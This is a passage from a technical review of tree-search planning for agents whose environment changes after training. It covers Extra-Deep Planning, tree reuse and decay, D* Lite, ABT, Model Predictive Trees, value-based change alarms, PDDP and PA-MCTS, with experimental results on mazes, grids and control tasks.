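Each result is an average over ten networks, trained with different random seeds, and ten test runs per network. The test runs differed only in chance events inside the program, such as the order in which the search tried new actions. The score is the discounted return, which is 0.95^t if the agent reaches the goal after t steps and zero if it never does. If the openings are at the very ends of the walls, the shortest route takes 14 steps in LR, LL and RR and 28 in RL, so the best possible scores are 0.49 and 0.24.

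Tamassia and Böhmer compared EDP with standard AlphaZero, which uses PUCT, and a version that uses UCT. They tuned the exploration constant C for both baselines, so these were already greedy or nearly so.

EDP reached optimal performance in all the changed mazes. Its lead over the baselines was largest when both openings had moved (from LR to RL or from RL to LR), which completely reversed the route. In those two mazes, standard AlphaZero barely improved even with a fairly large budget, while EDP solved both with a small one.

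Tamassia's earlier thesis reports slightly weaker results for EDP on the harder reversal, from LR to RL. EDP was the only agent to score above zero, but it came close to the optimum only with high budgets. The thesis and the paper may not use identical versions of EDP. The paper describes EDP as choosing its real moves by visit counts, whereas the program in the thesis used a different rule both to average values and to choose moves. That rule weights each action by exp(βQ) divided by the variance of its value estimate. With β at 10, as in the maze runs, an action whose value is 0.2 higher gets about seven times the weight if the variances are equal, so the zeros from blocked loops count for less. The rule does not explain EDP's success, because Tamassia also gave it to AlphaZero, whose score on both reversed mazes stayed near zero with β at 0, 10 or 100 and C at 0 or 0.1.

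### Which component does the work

Tamassia and Böhmer tested what each part of EDP contributes by removing one part at a time and repeating the test on the two reversed mazes. Tamassia did the same on a task called SLALOM, where agents trained on an empty grid and were then tested with obstacles added. The obstacles forced them to walk some distance in a direction that had been clearly wrong in training. Complete EDP was almost optimal on SLALOM even with very small budgets, on both 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 grids.

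| Change to EDP | Reversed mazes | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1 instead of 0 | Much worse with small budgets, less so with large ones | Little harm, and slightly better on the small grid |
| No tree reuse | Worse still, but the loss also shrinks with budget | Worse, mainly on the large grid |
| No loop blocking | Close to zero at every budget | Almost complete failure, even on the small grid |

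The version without loop blocking was still greedy and still reused its tree, so greediness and tree reuse did almost nothing by themselves in these tasks. Likewise, the tuned baselines searched with C at or near zero and failed on the reversed mazes. The version with C at 1 was less greedy but still blocked loops and reused its tree, and it did well when the budget was large enough. Loop blocking therefore explains the difference between failure and success. Greediness mainly reduces the budget needed to succeed, though it did not do so reliably on SLALOM.

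Loop blocking may also explain why a high C did so little harm on SLALOM. Exploration takes many visits when each node has four moves to try. With loops blocked, a cell in open space has at most three moves left after the first step, a cell beside a wall has two, and a corner has one, so the exploration bonus leads to fewer visits to useless moves.

None of the runs described here added only loop blocking to an otherwise standard AlphaZero with a high C and no tree reuse. Tamassia and Böhmer report that each component of EDP helps only modestly on its own, so EDP's success depends on combining them.

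In Tamassia and Böhmer's test with 512 nodes, counts of how often the search visited each cell show that without loop blocking, it never got past the wall. With loop blocking, the search reached the goal several times and spent most of its budget in that direction. Tamassia found the same contrast on the small SLALOM grid.

On the large SLALOM grid, the goal was too far away for a single search to reach, even with loops blocked. Blocking loops did lead the search to examine many more cells around the obstacle instead of concentrating on the corner. The agent did not solve the task consistently with this change alone, but it did when it also kept its search tree from one move to the next.

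### A dead end that was too large

EDP did much worse on NARROW, a task in which a wall has a narrow passage and an agent that misses it walks into a dead end. On the 16 by 16 grid, EDP did no better than the baselines, and its score began to rise only at the highest budget. A planner that penalises the places where it detects a change solved this task.

The likely reason is that loop blocking compares a state only with the states above it on the same path. If two paths reach the same cell without crossing themselves, the tree still contains that cell twice, and the search has to correct the value of each copy separately. A corridor has only one such path to each cell, but open space has many. An empty grid of 8 by 8 cells has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, and a grid of 16 by 16 has about 155 million. A large dead end can therefore use up the budget even if no path in it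 repeats a cell.

The zeros may add to the problem, because the narrow passage produces bumps that lower its value. The thesis has no experiment that separates these two explanations.

Merging repeated states across the whole tree would address the first one. Czech and colleagues did this for chess by replacing the tree with a graph, so that different move sequences reaching the same position can share the search results for that position. They did not test it in a changed environment.

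### Loops in a continuous world

A car on a road almost never returns to exactly the same state, so blocking exact repeats would have little effect. Moerland and colleagues had already proposed treating two states as the same if the distance between them is below a threshold η. Tamassia used this rule in CarGoal, a simulated task in which a car has to reach a goal.

The car's state consists of two position coordinates, its heading and its speed. At each quarter-second step, the agent chooses one of ten actions, each combining one of five steering angles with either speeding up or slowing down (or reversing). The car takes 16 steps to reach top speed from a standstill. Unlike the agent in the maze, it can't turn aside at the last moment, so it has to find an obstacle well in advance.

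The agents trained without obstacles, then faced either many scattered parked cars that were easy to drive around or a long queue of parked cars across the way. In both layouts, EDP earned clearly higher returns than the baselines and collided less often. Its advantage in avoiding collisions was smaller among the scattered cars, where it sometimes hit something and still reached the goal, although agents that collided rarely got free.

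For these runs, Tamassia set η to 0.03 and C to 0.1, so the search was not completely greedy. The threshold for counting two states as a repeat is strict. One step of acceleration normally changes the speed by 0.25, so if the program compares the four numbers without rescaling them, two successive states can count as a repeat only in special cases, mainly when a car already touching an obstacle pushes against it again. The rule would also detect a car that rocks back and forth and returns to its starting point. A much larger threshold could block useful manoeuvres, such as backing up a little to get a better angle.

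Tamassia did not remove EDP's components one at a time in CarGoal. The results show that the combination can work with continuous states and ten actions, but not how much of the improvement came from blocking loops.

### When returning to a state is the right thing to do

Loop blocking assumes that a plan gains nothing by returning to an earlier state. Tamassia gives several tasks where this assumption could be false, such as driving laps, making a return trip, or revisiting a place to collect more resources. Whether such a plan contains a loop depends on what the state includes. If the state includes the amount collected so far, the second visit is a different state, and the search will not block it.

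Chance events cause a more serious problem. In the standard version of Frozen Lake, the agent slips sideways two-thirds of the time. It starts in a corner, so it can choose a good move, slip against the edge and stay where it was. EDP would then block that move and give it a value of zero because of one unlucky simulation.

EDP also needs the full state to be observable. If two different places look the same to the agent, the search may wrongly treat progress as a loop and block the way forward.

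In traffic, the best plan may be to wait until the road clears, but EDP would rule out waiting as a loop if the state included only the agent's own position and speed. Including the other cars' positions avoids this, because each moment of waiting is then a new state. The experiments did not face this problem because the mazes and car parks changed only once.

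## Keeping a search tree from one move to the next

Most AlphaZero programs discard the search tree after every move. Extra-Deep Planning (EDP) keeps the part that follows from the move just made, and it did worse in the changed mazes without this step. However, those mazes changed before the first search. A tree built before a change can mislead an agent for several moves, even if the agent's model is correct by then.

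### Which part of the tree survives

Under the simplest rule, the child node for the action just played becomes the new root. The program deletes the old root and all its other branches but keeps the visit counts and mean values below the new root. In Tamassia's version, only the simulations that the next search adds count toward the planning budget.

With a correct model and no random events, this child always holds the state the agent has reached. Tamassia and Böhmer use a more general rule. They look among the old root's children for one whose state matches the agent's current state, and start an empty tree if there is none. Several children may match, as when an agent in the corner of a grid stays where it is whether it tries to move up or left. In that case, they pick the child with the deepest subtree, because EDP depends on looking far ahead.

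Keeping the tree saves more work when the tree is deep than when it is wide. In a complete tree of N nodes where every parent has b children, each subtree below the root has (N − 1)/b nodes. After a move, the agent therefore keeps 21 nodes of an 85-node tree with four children per parent, but 84 nodes of an 85-node chain. In the corridor with the closed opening, at least 61 of EDP's 64 expansions went through the move to the left, so the agent keeps those expansions when it moves left.

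Keeping the tree need not use up more and more memory. Suppose that each search adds B nodes and that a fraction 1/|A| of the tree survives each move, where |A| is the number of actions. Tamassia and Böhmer show that the size of the tree then approaches

B · (1 + 1/|A| + 1/|A|² + …) = B · |A| / (|A| − 1)

With a budget of 64 and four actions, the limit is about 85 nodes if the search spreads its visits evenly, but a greedy search does not. If a fraction f of the tree survives each move, the limit is B/(1 − f), or about 1,365 nodes in the corridor, where f is 61/64. Longer paths also take more time to follow and update. *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing* (2020) limits the growth by setting the old tree aside and copying a node into the new one only when the new search selects it.

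### When a kept tree is stale

A kept tree is stale if the world has changed since the search built it. It is also stale if the agent has since updated its model or value network, because the nodes still contain the old predictions. In a game of chance, part of a tree can become useless even without these changes, if the dice lead to a different state from the one the search explored.

Discarding the tree does not help when the wrong values come from the network, because a new tree can contain them too. In the maze experiments, every transition in the tree was correct and only the network's estimates were out of date, so discarding the tree would have lost the corrections made so far. But when the bridge closes while the car is driving, the tree still contains simulated drives across it, so keeping the tree preserves the error.

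Giving the planner an updated map does not stop those drives. In Tamassia's program, each node stores a state, and the search calls the simulator only when it adds a new node, so if the tree already contains the step across the bridge, the search never simulates that step again. New simulations follow the stored step to the far side and return high values from there, no matter how large the budget is.

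An open-loop search avoids this problem. Its nodes stand for sequences of actions instead of fixed states, and each simulation replays its actions from the root. *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (Soemers, Sironi and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of search because many of its games contain random events. If the map has been updated, the first new simulation along the bridge road would run into the barrier.

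### How long the old visits dominate

Even an open-loop search may need several moves to correct an old average. Suppose the node for the bridge road has 400 visits with an average value of 0.8, so its returns add up to 320. The bridge then closes, and every new visit returns 0. After m new visits the average is

320 / (400 + m)

If the ring road is worth 0.5, the bridge road looks better until m exceeds 240. With a budget of 64 simulations per move, three moves provide 192 visits, so even if every simulation goes to this node, the average doesn't drop below 0.5 until the fourth search. By then, the car has driven three steps closer to the bridge.

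An agent that plays the most visited action may take far longer to switch roads. By then the bridge road has 641 visits, and a ring road with none would need more than ten further searches to overtake it. Soemers and colleagues avoid this second delay by having their agent play the action with the highest average.

If the agent had discarded the tree, the first simulation to return 0 would have set the bridge road's average to 0. An old value network would slow this down. If the barrier behaves like the closed door, with an old value of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.95, the average falls below 0.5 after 19 bumps, which still fit into a single search. But discarding the tree also throws away what the agent had worked out about the ring road, which is still correct.

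### Limits and discounts

Tamassia and Böhmer suggest limiting how many times in a row the agent can reuse a tree before starting a new one. They propose this to save memory and time, but it would also limit how long a stale result could remain in use. But the agent would discard a tree at the limit even if the tree was still good.

Soemers and colleagues instead multiply all visit counts and total scores in the kept tree by a decay factor between 0 and 1 before each search. The averages stay the same, but new results then shift them faster. The table shows the effect on the bridge road, again assuming that all 64 new visits per move go there and return 0.

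| Decay factor | Average after 1 search | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no decay) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a factor of 0.5, the bridge road falls below the ring road in the second search instead of the fourth, but correct results fade just as fast. If all visits go through one branch, the old results are limited in the long run to the weight of 64 visits with a factor of 0.5, and 256 visits with a factor of 0.8. A factor of 0 deletes all the counts and scores but keeps the nodes. This is harmless in an open-loop tree, but a tree with stored states would still contain the step across the bridge.

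The idea came from *Real-Time Monte Carlo Tree Search in Ms Pac-Man*, whose agent had 40 milliseconds per decision and kept its tree for several moves. Soemers and colleagues worked under the same time limit. They combined decayed reuse with seven other improvements and raised the average win rate over sixty games from 31.0 to 48.4 per cent. They used decay because of the random outcomes within each game. The rules did not change while the agent played.

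### Repairing a map of distances

An agent that knows which streets have changed can limit its repairs to the results that depend on them. Koenig and Likhachev (2002) introduced D* Lite, an algorithm for doing this. It guides a robot that has an incomplete map, assumes unknown cells are free, and finds obstacles as it moves.

D* Lite searches backwards from the goal and stores an estimated distance to the goal, g(s), for each cell it needs. Because these distances do not depend on the robot's position, they remain useful as it moves. For each cell, the algorithm also computes a second estimate from the neighbouring cells:

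rhs(s) = min over s′ of [ c(s, s′) + g(s′) ]

Here c(s, s′) is the cost of moving from s to its neighbour s′, and rhs is 0 at the goal. A cell is consistent if its g and rhs are equal. When a street closes or opens, its cost changes, and D* Lite queues any cells this makes inconsistent. It first processes the cells that could lie on the shortest route, using a heuristic for their distance from the robot.

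If g is too high because a shorter route has opened, the algorithm lowers g to rhs. If g is too low, the algorithm sets it to infinity and then checks the cells that relied on it.

Setting g to infinity avoids the slow correction seen at the closed door. Suppose the cell in front of the barrier has a stored distance of 7 and the next cell back has 8. After the closure, the first cell's only way out is through the second, so its rhs is 9, but that 8 was calculated for a route across the bridge. If the algorithm accepted the 9, the two cells would keep raising each other's distances by small amounts. Instead, D* Lite removes the old distances cell by cell back to the junction, where the ring road provides a valid distance of 20. It can then stop, even if it has not calculated new distances for the cells near the barrier, because the car no longer needs them.

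Koenig and Likhachev proved that D* Lite expands each cell at most twice per replanning and never expands a cell whose stored distance was already correct. On random grids from 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 cells, with 10 to 40 per cent of the cells blocked, they compared it with planning from scratch using A*, a standard shortest-path search, and with a version of D* Lite without a heuristic. D* Lite needed fewer expansions than either, in the most extreme case by more than a factor of seven. However, the A* version replanned whenever the robot saw a new obstacle, even one off its path. If A* replans only when an obstacle blocks the path, D* Lite loses its advantage on small grids.

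According to IDM Lab's *Fast Replanning*, a Mars rover and the car that won the DARPA Urban Challenge for driverless vehicles used variants of these ideas.

D* Lite needs an explicit map and actions whose outcomes are certain. Its parent algorithm, LPA*, searches forwards from the start and could use old value estimates as its heuristic, but only after some kinds of map change. The heuristic's estimate of a cell's distance to the goal must not exceed a neighbour's estimate plus the length of the step between them. Exact distances from before a closure still satisfy this condition, because a closure cannot shorten any step. After a shortcut opens, the old distances may violate it, and the search could miss the shortcut.

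### Repairing sampled futures

Tree search usually works with sampled futures instead of exact distances. *An Online POMDP Solver for Uncertainty Planning in Dynamic Environment*, by Kurniawati and Yadav, showed how to repair these sampled futures. Their algorithm, Adaptive Belief Tree (ABT), is for robots that cannot observe their exact state and so plan with a belief, a probability distribution over possible states.

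Besides the tree, ABT stores every simulated episode as a list of states, actions, observations and rewards. An action's value is the average discounted return of the episodes that passed through it. When the model changes, ABT makes the following repairs.

1. It looks up which stored episodes contain a state affected by the change.
2. In each of them, it finds the first affected state and keeps the episode up to the step before. If that would leave nothing to reuse, it deletes the episode.
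3. It simulates the rest again in the new model with the same actions. If those actions are now clearly bad, for example because they hit a new obstacle, a simple motion planner supplies better ones.
4. It removes the old returns from the averages and adds the new ones.

If all 400 simulated drives in the earlier example crossed the bridge, ABT would replace all 400 returns, so new visits wouldn't have to outweigh the old ones. But it would have to re-simulate parts of up to 400 drives, which is more than the 241 new visits that pushed the average below 0.5. Repair saves the most work when a change affects few of the stored episodes.

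Kurniawati and Yadav compared ABT with POMCP, a planner that started from scratch at every step, on three simulated tasks whose models changed during the run. In one, an underwater vehicle learned of obstacles at step 10 and of a vortex at step 20. In the other two, a robot looked for or assisted an elderly person whose movements changed as new furniture arrived. Where they tested ABT with two sample sizes, the table shows the results for the larger. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

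| Task | Reward, POMCP | Reward, ABT | Time per step, POMCP | Time per step, ABT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater navigation | 139 ± 48 | 186 ± 38 | 754 ms | 43 ms |
| Home care | 2,251 ± 276 | 2,509 ± 105 | 1,934 ms | 40 ms |
| Finding the person | 2,237 ± 142 | 2,594 ± 60 | 1,222 ms | 45 ms |

ABT was much faster on every task, but the confidence intervals for reward are clearly separate only on the last task. Reuse may not explain all of the speed difference, because ABT also prepared a first plan in advance and used a motion planner to estimate values. A repair took 87 milliseconds on average in the underwater task and less than 1.5 in the other two.

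ABT does not discover changes itself. Kurniawati and Yadav assume that a comparison of maps, or the user, identifies the affected states.

### Resetting the tree when a prediction fails

*Model Predictive Trees* (Lathrop, Rivière and colleagues, 2024) uses the agent's prediction errors to decide whether to keep the tree. Its planner, MPT, keeps the whole subtree below the best action and searches it further while the robot carries out that action. A feedback controller steers the robot towards the predicted state. If the real state still ends up more than a threshold τ away from the predicted state, MPT discards the tree and starts again from the real state.

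MPT can also update its model as it goes, but it does not recompute old branches, because that would mean going through every node. Lathrop and colleagues instead calculated how much harm the old branches can do. Let η be the most that the dynamics can change per step, ε the largest error of the current model, and K the search depth. A branch may become part of the real plan K + 1 steps after the search simulated it, so its model error can be as large as (K + 1)η + ε. In the long run, the distance between the robot and its planned path is then at most

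c · ((K + 1)η + ε) / (1 − α)

where α is the fraction of a deviation that can remain after one step of control, and c is a constant that depends on the controller. Suppose the dynamics drift by 1 millimetre per step, ε is 5 millimetres, α is 0.5 and c is 1. The limit is then 32 millimetres for a depth of 10 and 52 for a depth of 20. Deep trees save more work when the agent keeps them, but they also contain older predictions.

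This analysis applies to slow drift. When a bridge closes overnight, η is as large as the step that the car can no longer take, and the bound becomes useless. The reset test also reacts too late, because it compares only the state the car has just reached with the predicted one, so the car would keep its old tree until it failed to move at the barrier. A new toll would never trigger a reset, since the car would still arrive where the model predicted.

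To measure the value of reuse, Lathrop and colleagues simulated a car that pushes a barrel to a goal. The car had seven combinations of speed and steering to choose from, and planning used 200 simulations per step, each ten steps long. Averaged over many starting positions, MPT's reward was 37.64, compared with 16.79 for the same planner without reuse. The cross-entropy method averaged 23.63 when it started from scratch at each step and 28.97 when it started from its previous best plan. From one starting position, MPT needed 180 simulations per step to reach a total reward of 80, while the version without reuse did not reach 80 even with 30,000.

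There are about 282 million possible sequences of ten actions, so 200 simulations can try very few of them. Keeping the tree lets the planner build up knowledge of a good manoeuvre over several moves. The dynamics did not change in these simulations, so they test reuse under favourable conditions.

Lathrop and colleagues also tested MPT on a real vehicle that pushed a barrel around three obstacles for 12 seconds, planning five times a second with about 2,100 simulations each time. On average, about a third of the new simulations carried over to the next search. With a threshold of 0.5, MPT reset its tree three times, each time because the vehicle's heading or the barrel's position differed from the prediction. The model left out friction and deformation and did not change during the run, so each new tree had the same errors as the last.

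### Kept trees and learned values

Of these methods, only Tamassia and Böhmer's plain tree reuse has results with a learned value network. Soemers and colleagues scored simulated play with the game's own points, D* Lite computes distances from its map, and ABT estimates values with a motion planner or its existing plan. MPT assigned a value of zero to everything beyond its search depth, although Lathrop and colleagues mention that a trained network could be used instead. Tamassia suggests combining MPT's reset test with the AlphaZero methods for cases where the model is imperfect, but did not test the combination.

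Tamassia and Böhmer warn that reuse may be less effective, or even harmful, if the environment keeps changing and the agent does not properly account for the new changes. Their tests do not show how quickly EDP would recover from a change that happens while it is moving.

A learned value network would also make repair harder. ABT identifies outdated episodes by the changed states they contain. A simulated drive that ends three streets before the bridge contains none, so ABT would keep it unchanged. But if the value at the end of that drive came from a network trained on the old streets, that value would still include the trip across the bridge.

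## Deciding how far to trust what was learned before the change

A planner with an updated map can test an old value estimate before acting on it. It simulates the old policy on that map and checks whether the reward the network predicted still seems reachable. If it doesn't, the search can avoid that route without changing the network. Tamassia built three planners around such a test. Other methods mix old values with new ones at every decision, or plan cautiously until the agent has learned the new dynamics.

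### An alarm based on values

Tamassia's test uses only the old network and the current model, because many agents have no model of the old world. A robot may have trained in a simulator that is unavailable at deployment, or may have learned its values and policy without any model. An agent that still had a model of the old world could run the same plan in both models and see where the results differ.

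The test starts at the present state s₀ and follows the old policy's most probable action for n steps in the current model. It then computes

y_n = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γⁿ v(s_n)

where v is the old value estimate. If v correctly predicts the old policy's return and nothing on the route has changed, y_n equals v(s₀) for every n. The test raises an alarm at the first n for which

y_n / v(s₀) < 1 − ε

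The tolerance ε allows for the network's ordinary errors.

Suppose the only reward is 1 at a goal m steps away, and after t steps the agent meets an obstacle that leaves it where it is. The old value at that spot is γ^(m−t), so y_n is γⁿ · γ^(m−t). Dividing by the original value γ^m gives a ratio of γ^(n−t), so each bump lowers the ratio by a factor of γ. Setting the ratio equal to 1 − ε and solving for t gives the last safe step:

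t = n − ln(1 − ε) / ln γ, rounded down

The car in the earlier example is ten steps from home and three steps from the barrier. With γ = 0.95, its old value is 0.60, and y_n stays at 0.60 until the car reaches the barrier. The first bump lowers it to 0.57, a ratio of 0.95, and the second to 0.54, a ratio of 0.90. With ε = 0.08, which Tamassia used for some of the small grids, the alarm comes at the second bump, when n is 5. The formula gives 5 − 1.63 = 3.37, which rounds down to 3, the correct step.

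After the same two bumps, the average in ordinary MCTS is still 93 per cent of the old value. The alarm is faster because it uses only the latest return and responds to a small drop.

The test assumes that the model is correct. If the model were outdated, the ratio would stay at 1 and the test would not detect the change. The test also misses improvements, such as a new tunnel, because they can only raise the estimate. Finally, it assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. On slippery ice, a single simulated slip could be mistaken for a change in the world.

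Negative rewards are also a problem, because a ratio means little if the values can be negative. Tamassia suggests adding a constant c to every reward and treating a finished task as if it kept earning c forever, which raises every value by c/(1 − γ). However, this makes the test much less sensitive. With c = 1 and γ = 0.95, a value of 0.60 becomes 20.60. If the agent could then no longer earn any of the original reward, the estimate would drop to 20. The ratio would be 0.97, so a test with a tolerance of 0.05 would miss the loss.

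### Correcting for values that are too low at the start

Networks often underestimate states far from the goal. Suppose the agent is 30 steps from the goal and an obstacle blocks the way after 15. The correct old value at the start is 0.21, but the network gives 0.10. In front of the obstacle, it correctly gives 0.46. As the simulated agent walks to the obstacle, y_n more than doubles, from 0.10 to 0.21. With ε = 0.05, the agent must then bump into the obstacle 16 times before the ratio falls below 0.95, so the formula places the obstacle about 15 steps too far along.

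Tamassia's second version of the test compares y_n with the highest estimate so far on the same path rather than with v(s₀). In this example the highest estimate is 0.21, so the alarm comes at the second bump. If the network instead overestimates the starting state's value, the first estimate is usually the highest, so the two versions agree. A bad overestimate can then set off a false alarm in either version, and the only remedy is a larger ε.

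Tamassia compared the two versions on ten networks trained on an empty 16 by 16 grid, with an obstacle then placed 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 steps from the start. A grid without obstacles served as a check for false alarms. The agent simulated four steps ahead at first and added four more after each real step. Tamassia measured how much the alarm's timing and the estimated location differed from what perfect values would have given. The first version's errors grew with the distance to the obstacle, while those of the version with the running maximum were close to zero.

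The conditions favoured the test. All ten policies were optimal on the empty grid, and Tamassia had chosen ε = 0.05 because it avoided false alarms with these networks. The networks also received only coordinates. With images, a new obstacle would have changed their input, and possibly their estimates for the whole grid. Tamassia expects the test to still work in that case if the value and the policy err in similar ways, but did not try it.

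Obstacles may move the agent instead of stopping it. If each failed attempt pushes it one step away from the goal, the ratio falls by γ² per step and the alarm comes sooner. If each attempt pushes it one step closer, there is no alarm, but the agent is still making progress. Tamassia repeated the planning experiments with obstacles that deflected the agent clockwise or anticlockwise, and the planners' relative performance was much the same as before.

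### MiniTrees and MegaTree

Tamassia's MiniTrees algorithm follows the old policy without further planning until a four-step simulation raises an alarm. The alarm shows that the old route fails, but the agent still needs another one.

1. It keeps the simulated path up to the last safe step.
2. It divides the remaining budget equally among the states on that path and grows a separate search tree from each. With a budget of 64, four evaluations spent on the test and three safe states, each tree gets 20 expansions.
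3. Whenever a tree reaches a state that the network values at least as highly as the last safe state, the algorithm runs the alarm test again from there.
4. If the test raises no alarm, the agent follows the path to that state and then goes back to trusting the old policy.
5. If the budget runs out first, the agent takes one more step along the old route and continues to grow the remaining trees.

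Growing trees along the whole path allows for both a small detour just before the obstacle, as with a parked car, and a different route from the very start, which a closed door may require. The value condition in the third step stops the algorithm from just backing away, since a state a few steps back would also pass a four-step alarm test with the obstacle out of range.

Tamassia counts every evaluation against the planning budget, including those used for detection. Each candidate in the third step takes four evaluations, so ten failed candidates would use 40 of the 60 left after the alarm. MiniTrees therefore tests only states valued as highly as the last safe one, not every state that looks better than the agent's current position.

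The second algorithm, MegaTree, keeps its simulated path from one move to the next and adds four nodes each time. After five steps without an alarm, the path extends 16 nodes ahead. MegaTree grows one connected tree from the agent's position and uses its spare budget on this tree even before any alarm, so that an alternative may be ready.

Tamassia tested both on networks trained in empty grids, with obstacles added after training. The tasks were NARROW, which has a large dead end; SLALOM, which has a long detour; and SPARSE, which has small scattered obstacles that leave many of the old best routes open. The baselines were four AlphaZero variants with tuned settings.

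On 8 by 8 grids, MiniTrees and MegaTree beat the baselines on all three tasks. On 16 by 16 grids they still did well on SPARSE, but their scores dropped sharply on NARROW and were always zero on SLALOM. They can leave the old route only by finding a state beyond the obstacle, and on the large grids that state was often too far away to reach within the search budget. Detecting the change early helps little if the agent can't find such a state and has to continue towards the obstacle.

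### Penalties inside the search tree

Penalty-Driven Deep Planning (PDDP) runs the alarm test inside an ordinary tree search. Each iteration follows a path down the tree, and the network has already evaluated every node on it, so detection needs no extra evaluations and a single search can find many blocked places instead of one.

When the test raises an alarm on a path, PDDP subtracts a penalty p from the network's value for the node just after the last safe step. The old values predict what happens under the old policy, so the test is valid only while the search takes actions that policy might have taken. PDDP restarts the test whenever the search picks an action whose prior probability is below a threshold (0.1 in the grid tasks), and after any node that already has a penalty.

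PDDP searches greedily or almost greedily and reuses its tree. It also changes how values travel up the tree. In place of an average over all branches, a node with N visits gets the value

Q = r + γ · v/N + γ · (N − 1)/N · Q(best child)

where r is the reward for reaching the node. Penalties on the other children thus have no effect, so a corridor keeps its value even if most moves in it hit a wall. A penalty on the node itself fades as visits accumulate. With p = 1 and γ = 0.95, it lowers Q by 0.95 at the first visit but by only 0.095 once the node has ten. If the search finds a good route beyond a penalised node, the node can recover.

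PDDP beat the baselines on all the 8 by 8 tasks. It was the only planner to reach the optimal score on the large NARROW grid, given a large enough budget. Only EDP, a planner that uses no detection, reached the optimum on the large SLALOM grid. In the mazes with moved openings, PDDP matched or beat the baselines but scored zero on the harder reversal, from LR to RL.

Tamassia also removed PDDP's components one at a time on NARROW. Every removal lowered the score, and the losses were much larger on the 16 by 16 grid. On the small grid, penalties lowered the values of the overrated cells leading into the dead end well below those of the cells leading to the passage. Some penalties were mistaken. On the large grid, the cell to the agent's left lost 0.26 on average although nothing was wrong with it, but this did no harm because moving left was never a good idea there.

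PDDP's main weakness is the number of settings it needs. Tamassia used a penalty of 1 in the empty grids, 0.1 or 0.3 in the mazes and 0.2 in the car task. The best penalty depends on the scale of the values and on the kind of change, which an agent facing an unknown change would have to guess.

### Mixing old values with new ones

Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search (PA-MCTS), by Pettet and colleagues, does not look for the place where the world changed. It runs plain MCTS in the updated model, with random simulated play and no network. Only when the search has finished does it bring in the old action values, and it chooses the action with the highest

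α · Q_old(s, a) + (1 − α) · G(s, a)

Here G is the value from the new search and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the agent follows its old values, and with α = 0 it relies on search alone.

AlphaZero uses its old estimates inside the tree to guide which futures the search examines. PA-MCTS keeps them outside the tree, so they can't prevent the search from trying an action, but they can't guide it either, and random play has to find the rewards. In early informal tests, Tamassia found that MCTS with random play stayed far from optimal in most of the modified grids, even with large budgets. In such a grid, G would be close to zero for every action, and PA-MCTS would mostly follow its old values.

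Pettet and colleagues give a condition under which the mixture picks the best action. Let d be the largest error of the old action values in the new environment, δ the largest error of the search, and ψ the difference in true value between the best action and the second best. The choice is then certain to be correct if

α d + (1 − α) δ ≤ ψ / 2

Suppose the ring road is better than the bridge road by 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.1. If the old values are off by up to 0.3 and the search by up to 0.05, α must be at most 0.2. If the change is mild and the budget small, with the old values off by up to 0.05 and the search by up to 0.2, α must be at least 0.67.

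The left-hand side is linear in α, so it is lowest at α = 0 or α = 1. Choosing α to minimise it therefore always means relying completely on the source with the smaller worst error, and the guarantee can't be used to explain why a mixture would beat both. In practice a mixture can beat both because the two sources err for different reasons and often lead to different wrong actions.

The agent does not know ψ, because ψ depends on the new environment. Pettet and colleagues offer a version of the condition that instead uses the difference between the two best actions before the change, but their derivation inserts an upper limit on ψ where it needs a lower one. When α = 1, their version always holds, which would mean the old policy is optimal after any change.

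They also bound d. If the transition probabilities from any state and action change by at most η in total, and rewards are at most R in size, then

d ≤ γ η R / (1 − γ)²

Pettet and colleagues call this bound loose. In Frozen Lake, where the agent used to move exactly as intended and now does so a third of the time, η is 4/3. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 13,200, which gives no practical help in choosing α because no value in this task exceeds 1.

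Instead, the agent can try several values of α in the updated simulator, with a small number of search iterations, and keep the one that earns the most reward. In the pole-balancing task, the best α with 25 iterations was nearly the same as with 100. It was mostly above 0.5 after small changes, and close to 0 after large ones if the search had many iterations. The trial runs took 80 seconds, compared with 430 seconds to retrain the old Q-network and almost nine hours to retrain AlphaZero. This method also depends on the simulator being up to date, because in an outdated one the agent would tend to choose an α that worked before the change.

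The table gives some of the results. The scores are averages, and the highest possible score in the pole task is 2,500. Originally, the pole weighed 0.1 kilograms and gravity was 9.8 m/s².

| Task and change | Old policy | Plain MCTS | AlphaZero, old networks | PA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, gravity 50 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| Pole, gravity 500 | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |
| Pole, mass 1.0 kg | 500 | 893 | 1,340 | 2,500 |
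| Pole, mass 1.2 kg | 1,250 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,716 |
| Pole, mass 1.3 kg | 475 | 904 | 1,346 | 904 |
| Frozen Lake, 43% intended moves | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Cliff Walking, 10% slips | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Lunar Lander, wind 20 | 113 | −119 | −253 | 113 |

The result at a gravity of 50 is the best evidence for mixing. Neither the old policy nor plain search could balance the pole for long, but the two together balanced it perfectly. PA-MCTS also needed only about a third as many iterations as AlphaZero at that gravity.

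PA-MCTS beat both the old policy and plain MCTS in only seven of the 17 changed settings that Pettet and colleagues report. In the other ten, it equalled the better of the two. In Cliff Walking, where the agent must walk past a cliff without slipping off, it gave the old values no weight once the ground was slippery. In Lunar Lander, it always matched the old policy. Knowing which source to trust is still useful, since the wrong choice would have led to much worse results in both tasks.

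AlphaZero did better than PA-MCTS at two of the heavier pole masses. Its poor scores in Lunar Lander are weak evidence of how well it adapts to change, because it also scored −286 without any wind, so it had evidently not learned the task.

PA-MCTS uses the same α in every state, which suits a change that affects the whole environment, such as stronger gravity. But a closed bridge makes the old values wrong only for routes that used it, so a single α would be too high near the bridge or too low in the rest of the city. PDDP avoids this problem because its penalties are local, but Tamassia did not test PA-MCTS on the same grids.

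### Caution while the new dynamics are unknown

Both approaches so far need a model of the changed world. *Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. An outside monitor alerts the agent that something has changed, but the agent has to find out what by acting.

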